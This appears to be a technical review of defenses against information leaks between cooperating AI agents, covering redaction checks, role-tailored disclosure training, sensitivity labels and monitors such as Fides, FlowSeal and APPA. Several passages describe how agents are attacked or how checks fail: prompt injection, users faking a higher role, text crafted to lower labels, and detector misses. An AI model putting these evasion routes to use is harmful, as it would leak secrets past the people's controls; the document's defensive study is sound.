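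ReCoNS transforms each forbidden value according to its type. It encrypts an account number into another number of the same format, which an agent with the key can decrypt. It replaces a name with a consistent pseudonym. A language model rewrites sensitive prose, and the detector checks the result. After three failed attempts, ReCoNS removes the passage. The detector is strict. When the model changed "pending harassment lawsuit" to "pending legal matter," the detector still counted it as a leak. In a sample of 35 passages, 27 rewrites passed on the first attempt, and ReCoNS removed the other eight.

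Before testing ReCoNS, Ogundoyin and Ikram measured how the arrangement of agents affects who receives restricted information. They took 485 scenarios from AgentLeak, set in business, finance, healthcare and law. They ran each one with a coordinator directing workers, with peers who could all message each other, and with a hierarchy, using two to ten agents. Something leaked in 61% to 63% of scenarios under every arrangement. But the share in which restricted information reached an agent that the arrangement added rose from 0% to 52.2%.

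The 0% is true by definition, because it comes from the original two-agent version, which has no added agents. The added agents never had permission to see the information. The result therefore shows that agents readily pass secrets to added agents, but not that one arrangement is always more dangerous. The 52.2% comes from a seven-agent hierarchy running Qwen3-32B with an attacker inside the system, and the rate was still 49.9% without an attacker. With other models, the rates in the larger groups ranged from 9% for Gemini 3.7 Flash to 66% for GPT-5-mini, and the hierarchy no longer stood out. A check therefore can't use the agents' arrangement to predict who will end up with a message.

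They then tested ReCoNS on 405 scenarios that they had not used to tune it. The first column of figures gives the residual disclosure, which is the share of restricted values that an unauthorized recipient could still read. The second gives the share of permitted values that the authorized recipient could still read. Presidio is an existing tool that removes fixed types of personal data, and blanket redaction removes everything the detector finds.

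| Method | Residual disclosure | Permitted values kept |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 96.7% | 0.0% |
| Presidio | 35.5% | 34.7% |
| Blanket redaction | 28.3% | 20.5% |
| ReCoNS, ignoring the recipient | 29.81% | 100% |
| ReCoNS | 29.25% | 94.1% |

ReCoNS leaks about as much as blanket redaction but keeps over four times as many of the permitted values. This is the benefit that a part-level check should have. (The 0.0% for no check is odd, since a system that changes nothing should keep every permitted value. Either the figure is a mistake or the measure doesn't work quite as described.)

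However, the evidence for that benefit is limited. The test had 34,581 restricted values but only 303 permitted ones, all from 10 of the 405 scenarios. ReCoNS kept 285 of the permitted values, and blanket redaction kept 62. ReCoNS also took its permissions from the same lists used in the evaluation, so the test doesn't cover cases where the permissions are wrong.

The fourth row also weakens the case for the method's main idea, which is to consider the recipient. A fixed list of fields that agents may share with anyone kept all 303 permitted values and leaked only 0.56 percentage points more. In this test, most of the advantage over blanket redaction came from having a list of permissions at all. Knowing the recipient should matter more in a company where department heads may see the salary bands and the scheduling agent may not.

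### Missed detections set a floor

Of the 34,581 restricted values, 10,116 got past ReCoNS. It had never detected 9,657 of them, or 95.5%. For another 452 it could not tell who the recipient was, and the last seven were cases where the detector still saw a leak after the transformation. As shares of all restricted values, that is

29.25% ≈ 27.9% missed + 1.3% recipient unknown + 0.02% after transformation

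Perfect decisions and rewriting would therefore have reduced the leakage by only 1.3 points. ReCoNS can only decide on and transform the values it has found, and everything else goes out unchanged. Blanket redaction used the same detector and had nearly the same leakage. Any method that removes what it recognizes has this limit, however good its other steps are.

The risk of a leak grows with the number of restricted facts in a message. If the detector misses each fact 28% of the time, independently, the chance that at least one of three gets through is 1 − 0.72³, or about 63%.

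ReCoNS would probably let the layoffs through more often than average. It let through 17.6% of values such as names and addresses, 23.3% of values with a fixed format, and 55.7% of what Ogundoyin and Ikram call contextual values, which are sensitive because of what they mean. A layoff plan is a contextual value. The 55.7% is surprisingly high, because the detector's language model had found 39 of 40 protected values in a small preliminary test. One reason may be that this model didn't read tool calls, where detection was weakest.

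Commercial detectors have similar gaps. In the model card for its Privacy Filter, OpenAI (2026) warns that the filter can miss identifiers used only in one field and secrets split up by surrounding text. In long documents, it can misjudge where a sensitive passage begins or ends. It can also remove the names of public places and harmless strings that look like passwords.

A missed value leaks because ReCoNS sends whatever it doesn't recognize. A check could instead send only the parts it recognizes as permitted. The scheduling agent needs only hours and holidays, so most missed detections would then cause over-refusal rather than leaks. The check could still mistake "the second floor will be quiet after March" for news about opening hours, and it would be a nuisance for an agent with broader duties. Neither study tested this version.

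### Graduated disclosure

The other study, *Contextual Candour*, leaves the message undivided. A language model reads everything, including what the recipient may not see, and learns to write an answer that suits the recipient's role. The researchers call this graduated disclosure, in contrast to systems that either answer in full or refuse. For example, the model might tell an intern that the company was profitable and an executive that revenue was $42.5 million.

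"Authorization Mixup Attacks" gives two reasons for not filtering the text before the model receives it. First, a single passage may contain both public growth figures and a confidential acquisition, so a filter would have to withhold too much or too little. Second, a model that hasn't received the revenue figures can't accurately summarize them as "profitable".

They trained the model by reinforcement learning. It writes four answers to each question, another language model scores them, and training makes the better ones more likely. The score has three components:

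reward = format + graduated disclosure − leak penalty

The format component is +1 if the model keeps its reasoning separate from its answer and −1 otherwise. The separation matters because the reasoning may mention secrets.

The graduated disclosure component compares the answer with a target for the role. The scoring model estimates how much of the answer comes from each sensitivity band, counts the figures in it and rates its depth. One term in the score is 2.0 times the share of authorized content minus 1.2 times the share of unauthorized content, so this term is 2.0 for a fully authorized answer and 0.4 for one that is half unauthorized. Other terms penalize answers that are too detailed for an intern or too vague for an executive.

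The leak penalty applies to each unauthorized fact in the answer:

penalty = 3.0 × (0.85*c* + 0.15*m*)

Here *c* is the scoring model's confidence that the fact leaked, and *m* is 1.0 for an exact statement, 0.9 for a paraphrase and 0.6 for an approximation. At full confidence, the penalty is 3.0 for stating the exact revenue and 2.82 for rounding it, so the model barely reduces its penalty by being slightly vague about a secret.

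Both main components were necessary. Without the leak penalty, the share of answers with a leak rose from 6% to 31% in the researchers' best model. Without the graduated disclosure component, the share rose to 30%, and all four roles got similar short answers.

The researchers used two data sets. GRADIENT has 100 invented company records, each with eight layers of information, from public descriptions to board decisions. Interns may see one layer, analysts three, managers six and executives all eight. MEDINOTE has 2,114 clinical records, each with six layers, and the recipients are administrative, support and medical staff. In both data sets, the model receives a continuous text that mixes all the layers, so it faces much the same task as the personnel agent writing to a colleague.

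The main measure was the appropriate disclosure rate, the share of answers that are correct and reveal nothing unauthorized. The baselines were a prompt stating the policy, a gate that decides whether to answer, ordinary training on sample answers, and the same training combined with the prompt.

| Model | GRADIENT, trained for graduated disclosure | GRADIENT, best baseline | MEDINOTE, trained for graduated disclosure | MEDINOTE, best baseline |
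|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 90.3% | 48.5% | 85.9% | 40.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 81.8% | 50.8% | 53.1% | 43.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 78.1% | 42.8% | 67.7% | 39.3% |

Overall, graduated disclosure reached 53% to 90%, against 7% to 51% for the baselines. The gate's results are most relevant to authorization mixups, because the gate allows or refuses each question as a whole. Once it allowed an answer, nothing controlled what the answer contained, and 50% to 63% of its responses leaked something.

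The comparison is less one-sided with a stronger model. With only the policy in its prompt, GPT-5.1 scored 79.2% on GRADIENT and 69.6% on MEDINOTE. Both scores were higher than Gemma's after training. When the researchers had GPT-5.1 filter the untrained Qwen model's answers, the leak rate on GRADIENT fell from 46.5% to 10.4% and appropriate disclosure rose to 82.8%. Training did better, but an operator who can't retrain an agent could get most of the benefit from a filter, though every answer would need a second model call.

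An agent can score high without giving recipients everything they were allowed to have, because an answer counts as correct if it is consistent with the record, even if it leaves out permitted details. In one sample reply, an intern who asks about the next steps in a hiring plan learns that the personnel team is working on it and will keep everyone updated. As with the defense rate in AgentSafe's test, an agent can score well by saying very little. The researchers partly address this by having GPT-5.1 compare answers that didn't leak, and it judged the trained Qwen model's answers about as good as the baselines' or somewhat better. But they don't report the share of permitted facts that reached each role.

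The method assumes that the system has already authenticated the recipient's role, as it has in a pure mixup, and relies on other defenses against prompt injection. In a small test with 100 questions from interns, the trained Qwen model leaked in at most eight cases when the user claimed a higher role, compared with up to 73 for a model that was only prompted. The trained Qwen model never leaked when the user tried to override its instructions, but the trained Llama and Gemma models were more vulnerable to such attempts.

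### Topics that share a sentence

A check can separate the new opening time from the reason for it because the first half of that sentence makes sense alone. Some requests are useless once the sensitive part is removed. If the personnel agent asks for a room for the second-floor team's farewell party, the scheduling agent can't book it without learning that the team is leaving.

*LLM-Redactor* (2026), a comparison of eight ways to protect private information in prompts, found a similar problem with identities. A phrase like "a senior executive whose spouse works at a competitor" can identify someone without naming them. Neither masking words nor having a model rephrase the text removed that information, because the prompt was about that relationship.

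In *RedacBench*, Jeon, Kim and Shin (2026) measured how much permitted content is lost when sensitive content is removed. They listed 8,053 facts that a reader could infer from 514 real emails and essays, and marked which ones violated a given security policy. Masking words removed 36% to 52% of the sensitive facts and kept 73% to 85% of the permitted ones. Having a model rewrite the text removed more, but the method that removed the most sensitive facts (80.9%) kept only 37.6% of the permitted ones. All the models date from 2025, so current ones may manage a better balance. Rewriting can also add errors. In a check of one model's output, 3.4% of the statements had no basis in the original.

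Contextual Candour tests entangled text fairly directly because its records mix all the layers, though not necessarily within one sentence. ReCoNS also rewrote contextual passages. A language model estimated that ReCoNS's changes to contextual values preserved 69% of the meaning.

### References from one part to another

Dividing a message can hide what a part is about. "They leave at the end of March" sounds harmless unless the check also sees the previous sentence, which names the second-floor team. Removing a part can also make the remaining text unclear. In the example reply, readers need the sentence before "It closes on the first Monday in May" to know that "it" is the office.

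The clue that a piece is sensitive may also come later in the text. Jeon and colleagues had GPT-4.1-nano redact texts one piece at a time, with access to the earlier pieces but not the later ones. It removed 55.2% of the sensitive facts, compared with 64.1% when it saw the whole text. It also kept more of the permitted facts, 60.9% instead of 52.6%, so the drop was partly due to removing less overall. Jeon and colleagues attribute the drop in security to the missing later context.

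One remedy is to show the detector the whole message while it judges each part separately, though dilution can still affect a model that reads the whole message, even if it answers sentence by sentence. A check could instead rewrite every sentence to stand alone, so that "they" becomes "the second-floor team," and then rate the sentences one at a time, but this adds another step that can go wrong. Neither ReCoNS nor Contextual Candour measures this failure separately.

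### Removals that reveal something

If the reply to the scheduling agent ends with "[staffing information removed]," the scheduling agent learns that there is staffing news it isn't allowed to have. Models often add such remarks unprompted. In *Nothing to See Here*, Zhang, Jiang and Zhang (2026) had six models, including GPT-5.6, draft messages and reports from which a user had withdrawn an item. About half of the results mentioned the edit. A reader who saw only the result could recover the item from about 13% of them, sometimes because the model had written something like "I removed the password" and then quoted it.

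Most of these remarks came before or after the document, so sending only the document lowered the recovery rate to 0.6% in conversations and 2.9% in tasks where an agent worked with files. A filter that deleted sentences about the edit lowered it to 1.3% and 3.1%. The filter needed a list of names for the withdrawn item, and a part-level check would already have at least part of that list because it has just identified what to remove.

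A model can also reveal a secret without mentioning it. Holtzman and West (2026), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, gave five frontier models a secret word and asked them to write a story without revealing it. The word never appeared, but a second model choosing between two options identified it up to 79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With a stronger instruction to hide the word, the writing models avoided it so heavily that the second model did worse than chance, which also leaks the secret because an observer can reverse the second model's choice.

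This is an argument against graduated disclosure and for dividing the information before anyone writes the reply. A model that has seen only the hours and the holidays can't hint at the layoffs or conspicuously avoid them. It also can't offer a safe summary of what it hasn't seen. That limitation seems worth accepting for the scheduling agent, though perhaps not for an analyst who needs the general picture.

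Contextual Candour measures leaks by checking replies for unauthorized facts, and its sample replies show how a refusal can contain hints. Support staff in MEDINOTE may not see diagnostic information. When a staff member asks for a patient's test results, the reply withholds the results but mentions tests for a possible brain tumor and for blood in the stool. The ReCoNS tests checked only whether the protected value itself survived, not what a recipient could infer from a visible gap.

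### Permitted parts that imply the restricted one

A part-level check would pass both the staff list and the April seating plan, which together show who is leaving. *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (2025) calls this compositional leakage and demonstrates it in scenarios that divide a sensitive fact among several agents, so that no single answer reveals it. The paper tests two defenses. In the first, each agent reasons about what the questioner may be trying to infer, which reduces leakage but makes the agents less useful for ordinary requests. In the second, the agents consult each other before answering, which gives a better balance between preventing leaks and staying useful.

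Ogundoyin and Ikram looked for this kind of leak and found none. They checked 2,954 cases where a single source might imply the protected value, 3,195 pairs of communication channels and 172,949 pairs of agents. The detector flagged 550 of these, and all were false alarms. But many of their protected values were details, such as account numbers and dates of birth, that other facts seldom imply. We can learn little from this result about layoffs, which leave traces in seating plans, cleaning schedules and meeting calendars.

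Contextual Candour mostly avoids the question. The researchers generated the facts in each GRADIENT layer independently, so that nobody could infer a higher layer from a lower one. The facts in MEDINOTE's clinical notes are less independent, since a patient's symptoms can suggest a diagnosis, but the study does not separately measure such inferences.

Checking the message again after reassembly would help if the staff list and the seating plan were both in it. If the scheduling agent had received the staff list the week before, the check would also have to cover what the agent already had.

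## Attaching sensitivity labels to data and tracking them

Most of the restricted values that got past ReCoNS did so because its detector didn't recognize them. Labels avoid that problem because the system doesn't need to understand the message. The system marks data with a sensitivity level at the source and records which data each agent has read. Once the personnel agent has read the layoff plan, its next message counts as level 3, whether it describes the layoffs openly or only mentions that the second floor will be quiet after March.

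Tracking sensitivity labels catches rewordings that a detector would miss, but it also blocks a lot of harmless text. Most ways of unblocking that text require a person or system to judge what it means.

### From the source to the recipient

The basic procedure has three steps.

1. The system labels data where they are stored. The page with the office hours is level 1 and the layoff plan is level 3.
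2. Whatever an agent writes inherits the join, here the highest level, of everything in its context, which is the text the language model can see while writing.
3. Ordinary program code, outside the model, compares the result with the recipient's clearance.

The second step assumes the worst because nobody can reliably trace a single fact through a language model. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls this an open problem and says that when a model combines several sources, a system can currently only assume that the output carries all of their labels. *Kairos* (2026), a security monitor for agents, labels an outgoing action based on which known sensitive values appear in it. This blocks fewer actions but may miss indirect leaks, such as a remark about a quiet second floor that hints at the layoff plan without containing any value from it.

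The label is stored outside the model, so persuasive text can't change it. Even an attacker who controls every word the personnel agent writes can only produce a level 3 message.

The procedure depends on the source labels being correct. Files and databases usually have owners and permission lists already, so labeling them is easier than labeling newly written text. But if a manager first mentions the layoffs in an email labeled level 1, every summary of that email will be level 1 too. The join also doesn't catch parts that are harmless separately but reveal a secret together, such as the staff list and the April seating plan.

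### The two forms of the attack

In the request form of the attack, the scheduling agent asks about the hours, the holidays and the layoffs. Its question is labeled level 1 because the agent has never read anything higher. Mentioning layoffs does not raise the label, which depends on where data came from, not its subject. The question therefore passes, and a system that checked labels only on incoming requests would miss the attack.

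The system can check the data that the personnel agent uses either when the reply is finished or when the agent opens the documents. If it waits until the reply is finished, the reply is level 3 and the system blocks all of it, including the hours and the holidays. If it checks each document against the scheduling agent's clearance as the personnel agent opens it, the context stays at level 1, and the reply can include the hours and the holidays but not the layoffs. This is the ideal outcome and doesn't depend on the personnel agent's judgment, but like any check on reading, it comes too late if the plan is already in the context.

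In the disclosure form of the attack, the personnel agent has read the plan and puts a sentence about it into a note on the spring calendar. The note is level 3, so the system blocks it, whether an attacker planted the sentence or the agent added it by mistake while trying to be helpful.

### Fides

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents Fides, a Microsoft system that applies these ideas to a single agent and its tools. Fides attaches a label to each message in the agent's conversation, to each stored variable and, where needed, to individual fields of the data a tool returns. Each label has one part for confidentiality, such as a list of permitted readers, and another for whether the data come from a trusted source. Before the agent calls a tool, program code checks the labels against a policy. For example, the policy can require that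 every recipient of an email be permitted to read everything in it.

Fides also tries to keep restricted data out of the context. When a tool returns data with a more restrictive label than the conversation's current label, Fides stores the data in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name.

Suppose the personnel agent looks up the second floor and gets two fields, an opening time at level 1 and a departure date at level 3. The model receives the opening time and a placeholder for the date, so it can write a level 1 reply to the scheduling agent. It can also put the placeholder in a message to the head of personnel's agent. Fides then fills in the date and checks the date's label against that recipient. In effect, this is a part-level check that doesn't have to interpret text, because the database has already divided the data into fields. It doesn't help when both facts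 are in the same paragraph of a memo.

Sometimes the model needs information from a variable. It can open the variable, which raises the label of the whole conversation, or it can send a question to a separate language model that has no tools and must answer in a fixed format, such as yes or no. Fides records the format in the label, so a policy can be more lenient with a yes-or-no answer than with free text. A choice among *n* options carries at most log₂ *n* bits, so a yes-or-no answer carries at most one. One bit is too little to carry a malicious instruction, but it can be enough to reveal a secret, such as whether the second-floor team is leaving in March.

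Costa and colleagues tested Fides on AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt injection attacks on agents that do office, travel, banking and messaging tasks. An ordinary agent running GPT-4o fell for 152 attacks. After the researchers corrected cases that the benchmark had scored wrongly, no attacks succeeded against either the ordinary agent or Fides when label checks were on. The table gives the share of tasks completed when there was no attack.

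| Tasks | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent, label checks | Fides, label checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Messaging | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

The checks removed most of the ordinary agent's usefulness in messaging and banking, and hiding data in variables restored part of it. Fides did worse on travel, partly because GPT-4o had trouble using the variables. With o1, a stronger model, Fides completed 68% of the travel tasks.

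However, Fides hid data in this test only when they came from an untrusted source. Costa and colleagues relied on the policy checks to protect confidential data. The results are therefore good evidence that hiding data helps agents work better under label checks, but they don't show how well an agent would work with its layoff plans hidden.

Fides also controls only direct flows of data. Someone who can see which tools the agent calls, and in what order, may still learn something from its decisions, much as the scheduling agent could learn from the personnel agent's refusal to confirm meetings after March. Costa and colleagues rejected a stricter guarantee because it would essentially bar the agent from using any tool with publicly visible effects after reading a secret.

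### Label creep

Without hidden variables, labels have a serious drawback. One sentence about the layoffs makes the whole reply level 3, so the scheduling agent doesn't get the office hours either, just as it wouldn't with a perfect message-level check.

Labels can also block harmless replies that a perfect message-level check would release, such as one that mentions only the hours. Under the label rule, the personnel agent's context is level 3 from the moment it reads the plan, so even "The office opens at nine" is level 3 if the agent writes it afterwards. A context's level can rise but never fall, and its gradual rise as the agent reads more is called label creep. If 5% of the documents an agent reads are level 3, the chance that it has read none of them after 20 documents is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, assuming the documents are independent.

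*AgentKernel* (2026), a proposed operating system for agents, compares using one label for a whole session with labeling each item the agent derives from it separately. A single label is safe but makes the system impractical for interactive work. Separate labels make it much more usable, but the system must then work out which sources each item came from, and an attacker can write text that causes it to assign too low a label.

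Another approach is to change how the agents are arranged. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, measured how far this can help. Their November 2026 study used a simulation without any language models. Each simulated task had up to 20 tool calls, some of which needed the results of others, and the researchers divided the calls randomly among the agents. Some calls introduced a high-sensitivity label. Any agent that received labeled information, even just to relay it, kept the label for the rest of the task. The measure of lost utility was

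loss = (tool calls that introduce a high label or run under one) / (all tool calls)

They compared nine networks of five tool-using agents: a full mesh (in which every agent can contact every other), a star, a ring, a hierarchy and five random networks. The star and the hierarchy had extra agents to relay messages. They calculated Spearman correlations, which compare two rankings and run from −1 to 1. Loss had a correlation of −0.96 with density, the share of possible direct links that exist, and 0.87 with the average number of steps between two agents. In a sparse network, information passes through more agents before it reaches the one that needs it, and raises their labels on the way.

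For the company, this would mean letting the personnel agent write directly to the head of personnel's agent, instead of through a coordinator that also talks to the scheduling agent. But there would be more links to monitor. A full mesh of *n* agents has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 links, which is 10 for five agents and 190 for twenty.

Grouping the sensitive tools in a few agents also lowered the loss in every network. The company could give the layoff plan to one agent and the office hours to another, much like the Bell-LaPadula solution of using a second personnel agent that has never seen the plan.

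The correlations are less impressive than they look because they come from only nine networks, and the simulation assumes that relaying a message raises an agent's label, so networks with less relaying were bound to do fairly well. The measure also overstates the practical loss. It counts every call made under a high label, though such calls aren't necessarily blocked, and it includes the sensitive calls themselves, so with 10 sensitive calls out of 20 it can't fall below 50%. The avoidable part of the loss is more informative. With four sensitive calls, the star lost about 5 percentage points more than a network with exactly the links the task needed, while the hierarchy lost about 4 more and the ring about 3 more. Most of the loss would have occurred under any arrangement, which is why Gregory and colleagues conclude that system design isn't enough and that labels sometimes have to be lowered.

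### Keeping only the labels that mattered

Much label creep comes from data that an agent has read but not used. If the personnel agent answers a question about office hours while the layoff plan is in its context, the answer gets the plan's label even though it uses nothing from the plan.

*Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models* (Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues, 2025) proposed a way to drop such labels. The system looks for the inputs that influenced the model's answer, has the model rewrite the answer from only those inputs, and gives the new answer the join of their labels. For the question about office hours, it would discard the plan, regenerate the reply from the hours alone and label it level 1. In tests with an agent, the resulting label was more permissive in over 85% of cases than that of a baseline in which the model predicted the label by introspection.

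Writing the answer again makes this safe, because the model writes the second answer without the plan and so can't describe the layoffs. This is slower than adjusting the label on the original answer, but a mistake in judging the plan's influence then makes the answer somewhat worse and doesn't leak the plan.

Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sightline*, adjust the label instead. Their tool estimates which inputs the answer used by examining attention, the mechanism by which a language model draws on earlier parts of its input. They prove that, to a first approximation, an input can influence the answer only through the attention it receives, but also that weak attention doesn't rule out influence, so the tool can make mistakes. They used labeled examples to set its threshold so that it wrongly drops only about 1% of the inputs that mattered. At that setting, it correctly dropped 44% to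 66% of the inputs that didn't matter, and in a test with an agent it removed about half of the label creep.

The 1% is an average that holds when new cases resemble the examples. An attacker can look for unusual cases, such as a message in which the restricted input gets little attention but still determines a sentence. Repeated attempts also add to the risk. Even at a 1% miss rate, the chance of at least one miss in 100 independent attempts is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

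The method also has relatively few unnecessary labels to remove. In the open-source programs that Xu and colleagues examined, only 12% to 14% of the inputs to a language model had no effect on its output.

Neither method solves the mixup problem by itself. If the personnel agent's reply covers the hours, the holidays and the layoffs, the plan influenced it, so the correct label is still 3 and the hours remain in a level 3 message. To release the hours, the system could have the model rewrite the reply using only inputs at or below the scheduling agent's clearance, whether or not the other inputs influenced the original. This amounts to filtering what the agent reads, but after it has written a reply.

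### Declassification

The remaining option is to lower a label deliberately, a long-established practice in computer security called declassification. *Agent libOS* (2026), a system for running agents with restricted permissions, cites a standard way to describe a release policy by what information may be released, who may release it, and where and when. In *Agent libOS* itself, each approval works only once and only for the exact content and recipient, so an approval for the holiday calendar can't later cover a message with the layoffs added.

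A person or program still has to give the approval. Suppose the personnel agent drafts a note that is labeled level 3 because of what the agent has read, but appears to mention only holidays. Before the scheduling agent can receive the note, the system must establish that nothing in it comes from the layoff plan. The system can't use the label to decide this, because the label is what it is trying to correct. The decision requires judging the text itself, which labels were supposed to make unnecessary.

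A person can make that judgment, but people who have to approve many messages tend to stop reading them carefully. A fixed rule, such as "the opening-time field may always go out," is reliable but covers only cases that someone foresaw. A language model can handle any text, but it has all the weaknesses of language models used as permission checks, including dilution.

Labels at least make this judgment easier. The system needs it only when a note's label is too high for the recipient, and it has a record of which restricted documents the agent has read. It can give the checking model the layoff plan and ask whether the note reveals any of it. The model is then much more likely to recognize that the remark about the quiet second floor does.

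Designers disagree about how much to trust such a model. *GIF* (2026), a method for estimating how strongly each input influenced an output, lets the model make the final decision, because the user's request may require private information. Agent libOS lets a classifier veto a release or refer it to someone else, but never approve one. A mistake by the classifier then causes over-refusal instead of a leak, but people or fixed rules have to handle more of the approvals.

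### FlowSeal

In *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026) combined sensitivity labels with a language model that can declassify data. Their system, FlowSeal, protects a personal assistant that holds someone's private records.

1. The system registers each sensitive record with its owner and the people who may receive it. It can take this information from existing sources, such as the permission list of a document.
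2. When the agent reads a document or an email, program code notes which of the registered records it contained. Anything the agent derives from several records needs permission for all of them.
3. When the agent tries to send or share something, the code intercepts the call. It allows the call if the owner has approved the recipient and blocks it if the recipient is on a list of untrusted parties.
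4. For any other recipient, a separate language model compares the draft with the protected records the agent has read. It answers only "safe" or "blocked," since an explanation could itself reveal something.

The agent also has tools to ask the owner's permission and to request a draft with the protected information removed. If the personnel agent used FlowSeal, the checker would block its mixed reply, and the agent could then ask for a version with only the hours and the holidays. An agent that ignored these tools still couldn't send a message disclosing the layoffs unless the checker made a mistake. Shim and colleagues prove a theorem to this effect, with the same exception.

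The tests used eight attacks in which an outsider tried to get private records out of the assistant through ordinary conversation or collaboration. With FlowSeal, between 0% and 3.3% of the sensitive items leaked, depending on the attack. The assistant completed 72.4% of harmless requests, compared with 75.9% for the best of five existing defenses. That defense, a set of instructions about checking consent, leaked between 13% and 55% of the items under the researchers' three new attacks. Both the agent and the judge were DeepSeek models, and the leak rates changed little with models from OpenAI and Google.

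To find out which components mattered, the researchers changed them one at a time and repeated one of the attacks.

| Version of FlowSeal | Items leaked | Harmless requests completed |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.5% | 72.4% |
| No instructions to the agent | 8.8% | 74.4% |
| No interception of calls | 28.4% | 81.2% |
| Checker always answers "blocked" | 1.3% | 0% |
| Checker always answers "safe" | 24.9% | 79.4% |

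The last two rows show how much depends on declassification. The labels ensured that a check took place, but the language model decided what went out. When the checker blocked everything, the labels kept the records safe, but the assistant couldn't complete any harmless requests. (In this test, the system knew none of the recipients, and the owners ignored requests for permission.) When the checker allowed everything, about a quarter of the items leaked.

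The checker may handle mixed messages poorly. Shim and colleagues report that it can miss sensitive values when an agent rewords them or puts them inside compound sentences. It also blocks harmless messages that merely name a protected record. The harmless requests in the test mostly asked for general advice, so the 72.4% doesn't measure how often people who asked for permitted and restricted information together received the permitted part.

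FlowSeal also blocked too much sharing when disclosure was correct. In a separate test, the owner would agree to share the records if asked. With FlowSeal, only 32.7% of the records reached the person entitled to them, compared with 61% to 86% under the other defenses, mainly because the assistant asked for permission less often.

A small trial with real Gmail and Notion accounts compared FlowSeal with PrivacyChecker, the prompt that tells a model to list and judge each piece of information. Under one of the new attacks, 34.7% of the items leaked with PrivacyChecker and none with FlowSeal. The trial counted only facts that appeared word for word, so it would have missed paraphrases. The agent could also ignore PrivacyChecker's verdict, whereas FlowSeal could stop the message.

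Shim and colleagues didn't test Fides, and say its language model does all the enforcement. This conflicts with Costa and colleagues' description, in which program code checks the policy before each tool call. FlowSeal's real advantage in handling secrets is that it can release text the labels would block, though Fides can also do this in a limited way through yes-or-no answers.

### SafeFlow and APPA

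Two other systems from 2026 differ in what their labels record and in how they recover when the labels become too restrictive.

SafeFlow (Dai, Ying and colleagues, 2026) is designed for several agents working together. Its labels describe roles instead of levels. Two mark protected sources (sensitive data and credentials), four mark risky actions such as sending data outside the system, and one marks text meant to steer the agents' plans. A language model assigns some of the labels, and program code copies them along when one agent messages another or summarizes its work. SafeFlow holds back each risky action until it can examine the whole chain of events. It then allows the action only if the task requires it and the target is authorized.

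SafeFlow lowered the average attack success rate on four benchmarks of harmful tasks from 69.3% to 12.7%, while the completion rate for harmless tasks fell from about 95% to 91%. Removing the stage that carries labels from agent to agent weakened protection more than removing any other stage.

But SafeFlow's standard labels would probably not stop a mixup between two agents in the same company. The personnel agent's message would carry the label for sensitive data, but an internal message isn't one of the risky actions that SafeFlow holds back. An operator could add a label and a rule for this case before starting the system.

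*APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the clearance model. Its label is a list of permitted readers and a level of trust, and new data can only shorten the list or lower the trust. If a tool has no labels, APPA treats its data as unknown and blocks that data when a check depends on the missing information. APPA checks each tool call before it runs, using the label the call is expected to produce, and again when the result arrives. The early check matters for a tool that reads a confidential file and emails it in one step, because the email has already been sent by the time the result arrives.

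When APPA blocks something, it searches for a permitted way to proceed and offers it to the agent:

- An authority, which may be a person, a fixed rule or another model, can approve that one call. The approval doesn't change the label or carry over to the next call.
- A registered program can remove the restricted information from the data.
- The agent can start a temporary copy of itself. The copy reads the restricted data and returns an answer in a fixed format, and the original agent's context never includes the data.

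The personnel agent could use a temporary copy to consult the layoff plan and keep its own label at 1. The copy's answer might still be too sensitive to share. Kravchenko and colleagues point out that a fixed format limits how much information gets out but doesn't make that information public, so the operator must decide in advance which answers may have a lower label. This is still declassification, but of a few predefined answers instead of free text.

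APPA completed between 64% and 91% of tasks, depending on the benchmark and the model, and no attack succeeded in 1,320 runs. Those runs repeated 44 task designs, so they are weaker evidence than 1,320 separate tasks would be. The recovery options accounted for many of the completed tasks. In the company tasks, an agent running GPT-5.6 Luna completed 88% with the full system, 56.5% without temporary copies and 35% without the suggested ways to proceed. None of the tested attacks succeeded in any of these versions.

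## What happens when mixed messages are stored, summarized or forwarded

An agent that is allowed to receive a mixed message can save it, summarize it along with other material and send the summary to a third agent. The summary may lack much of the information that the first check relied on.

### Following one note

Suppose the personnel agent sends the head of personnel's agent a note about the spring. The note gives the office hours and holidays, and mentions that the second-floor team leaves at the end of March. The recipient has clearance 3, so even a perfect check would let the whole note through.

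The head of personnel's agent saves the note in a memory that several agents share. A memory like HierarCache would store the whole note at one level, and some systems have no levels. According to *AgentLeak*, the agent framework AutoGPT let any step of a task read anything in memory, and MetaGPT showed each agent's messages to all the others.

A week later, a briefing agent with clearance 3 summarizes the note and a cleaning schedule in one sentence: "From April the office opens at ten, and the second floor will be quiet." The scheduling agent asks for the briefing, and the briefing agent forwards it. The last check, on the forwarded message, can use only the sender, the recipient and a sentence of office news.

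| Step | What the next check may lack |
|---|---|
| Saving | The level of each topic, and the recipient for whom the personnel agent wrote the note |
| Summarizing | The original topics and wording, and the source of each statement |
| Forwarding | The name of whoever allowed the first disclosure, and any limits on passing it on |

A sensitivity label would stop the briefing, but only if the memory stores the label with the note and the briefing inherits it.

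### Leaks between agents

*AgentLeak* measured how much sensitive information ends up in places that users never see. It distinguishes seven channels: the final output, messages between agents, shared memory, the data sent to tools, the data that tools return, system logs, and saved files. The main experiment covered the first three channels in 1,000 invented scenarios. A typical scenario had 29 sensitive fields, and the task required only three of them.

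The researchers ran each scenario with five models, once with a single agent and once with a coordinator directing a worker. This gave 4,979 usable pairs of runs. A run counted as a leak if at least one forbidden field appeared, even in different words.

| Where the researchers looked | Runs with a leak |
|---|---|
| Final output, one agent | 43.2% |
| Final output, two agents | 27.2% |
| Messages between the two agents | 68.8% |
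| Shared memory of the two agents | 46.7% |
| Any of these three channels, two agents | 68.9% |

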